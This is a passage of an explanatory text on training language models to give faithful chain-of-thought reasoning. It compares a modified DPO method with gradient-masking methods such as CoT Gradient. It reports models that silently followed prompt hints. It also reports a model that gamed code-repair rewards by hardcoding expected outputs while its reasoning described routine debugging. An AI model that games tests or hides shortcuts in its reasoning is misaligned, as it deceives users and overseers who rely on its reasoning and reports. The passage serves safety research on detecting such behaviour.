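Ordinary DPO made explanations less faithful in both settings. With the smaller reward model, however, it reduced unfaithful explanations on BiasQA from 14.1% to 9.8%, so the effect depends on which explanations the reward model scores higher. The added admissions lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO.

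The benefit on Math Book was small. One likely reason is that the reward model scored right answers above wrong ones even when the right answers included an admission of using the solution. Copying the solution can therefore still score higher than an honest attempt that gets the wrong answer.

The method also gives no extra reward to responses that admit using the cue, because it adds the admission whether or not the response already contains one. It therefore mainly discourages using the cue, although models trained this way usually acknowledged the cue more often than models trained with ordinary DPO. The designer also has to know in advance which cue might matter and how to remove it. Where that is possible, the same check could supplement an entailment judge. Asking the tram question again without the professor's remark, or with a different number in the remark, could distinguish Model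 A from Model B.

### Changing how training reaches the reasoning

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the update that follows it. In an ordinary update, the program works backward from the rewarded text to calculate how each of the model's weights should change. These calculated changes are gradients. If a hint in the prompt helps the model get the answer right, the update can strengthen a direct connection from the hint to the answer, and the reasoning in between need not mention the hint. Jia and colleagues tested four ways to weaken that shortcut:

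- **Update mask:** during the update, the answer can draw on the reasoning but not directly on the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can still draw on the prompt, but no gradient passes through that connection.
- **CoT Gradient:** only the positions of the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- **FACT:** the program disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that the answer can't rely on it as easily.

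CoT Gradient worked best overall. It calculates each linear layer of the network as

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + (X \odot (1-m))\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b$$

where $X$ is the layer's input, $W$ its weights and $b$ a constant offset. The mask $m$ is 1 at the positions of the reasoning and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The function sg, for "stop gradient", leaves the weights' values unchanged but blocks any gradient to them. The two terms add up to the usual $XW$, so the layer's output is the same as before. In the tram example, the professor's remark would still affect what the model writes, but the weights would change only through what they do at the positions of the reasoning.

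In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint, which brought its accuracy close to 75%, but it rarely mentioned using the hint. All four methods made it mention the hint more often. CoT Gradient also made it much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer, so Jia and colleagues altered the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. With ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the value in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the value in the reasoning had a similar or larger effect.

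In the second experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were given faulty programs to repair and rewarded for passing visible tests. Under every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to cheat by writing programs that listed the expected outputs. These programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never revealed this and described routine debugging instead. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the list often appeared in the reasoning. The gradient mask made little difference. The larger model showed the same pattern.

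The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to hints the model had not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ordinary math problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints or make the model follow wrong hints less often. But when the model followed a wrong hint, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, that share fell as training went on.

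These methods need no judge or second model, but they add computation to each update. Both masks require handling every pair of tokens explicitly, which rules out the fast attention code that most training uses. The math experiment allows up to about 11,000 tokens, or roughly 120 million pairs for each attention head in each layer, and Jia and colleagues could not run either mask at that scale. CoT Gradient and FACT work with fast attention, and their extra computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

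Jia and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different seeds, which the results in *Why2Speak* suggest are necessary. Their measures of faithfulness also have limitations. When they compared two existing models, one of which acknowledged hints far more often, a measure of necessity based on hiding the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order. They rely mainly on gradient-based measures, which ranked the two models correctly but only estimate how the answer would respond to small changes.

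Because CoT Gradient leaves the reward unchanged, a designer could combine it with an entailment judge that checks the reasoning against a source. Jia and colleagues expect their methods to work with other rewards, but they trained only with rewards for correct answers and passed tests.
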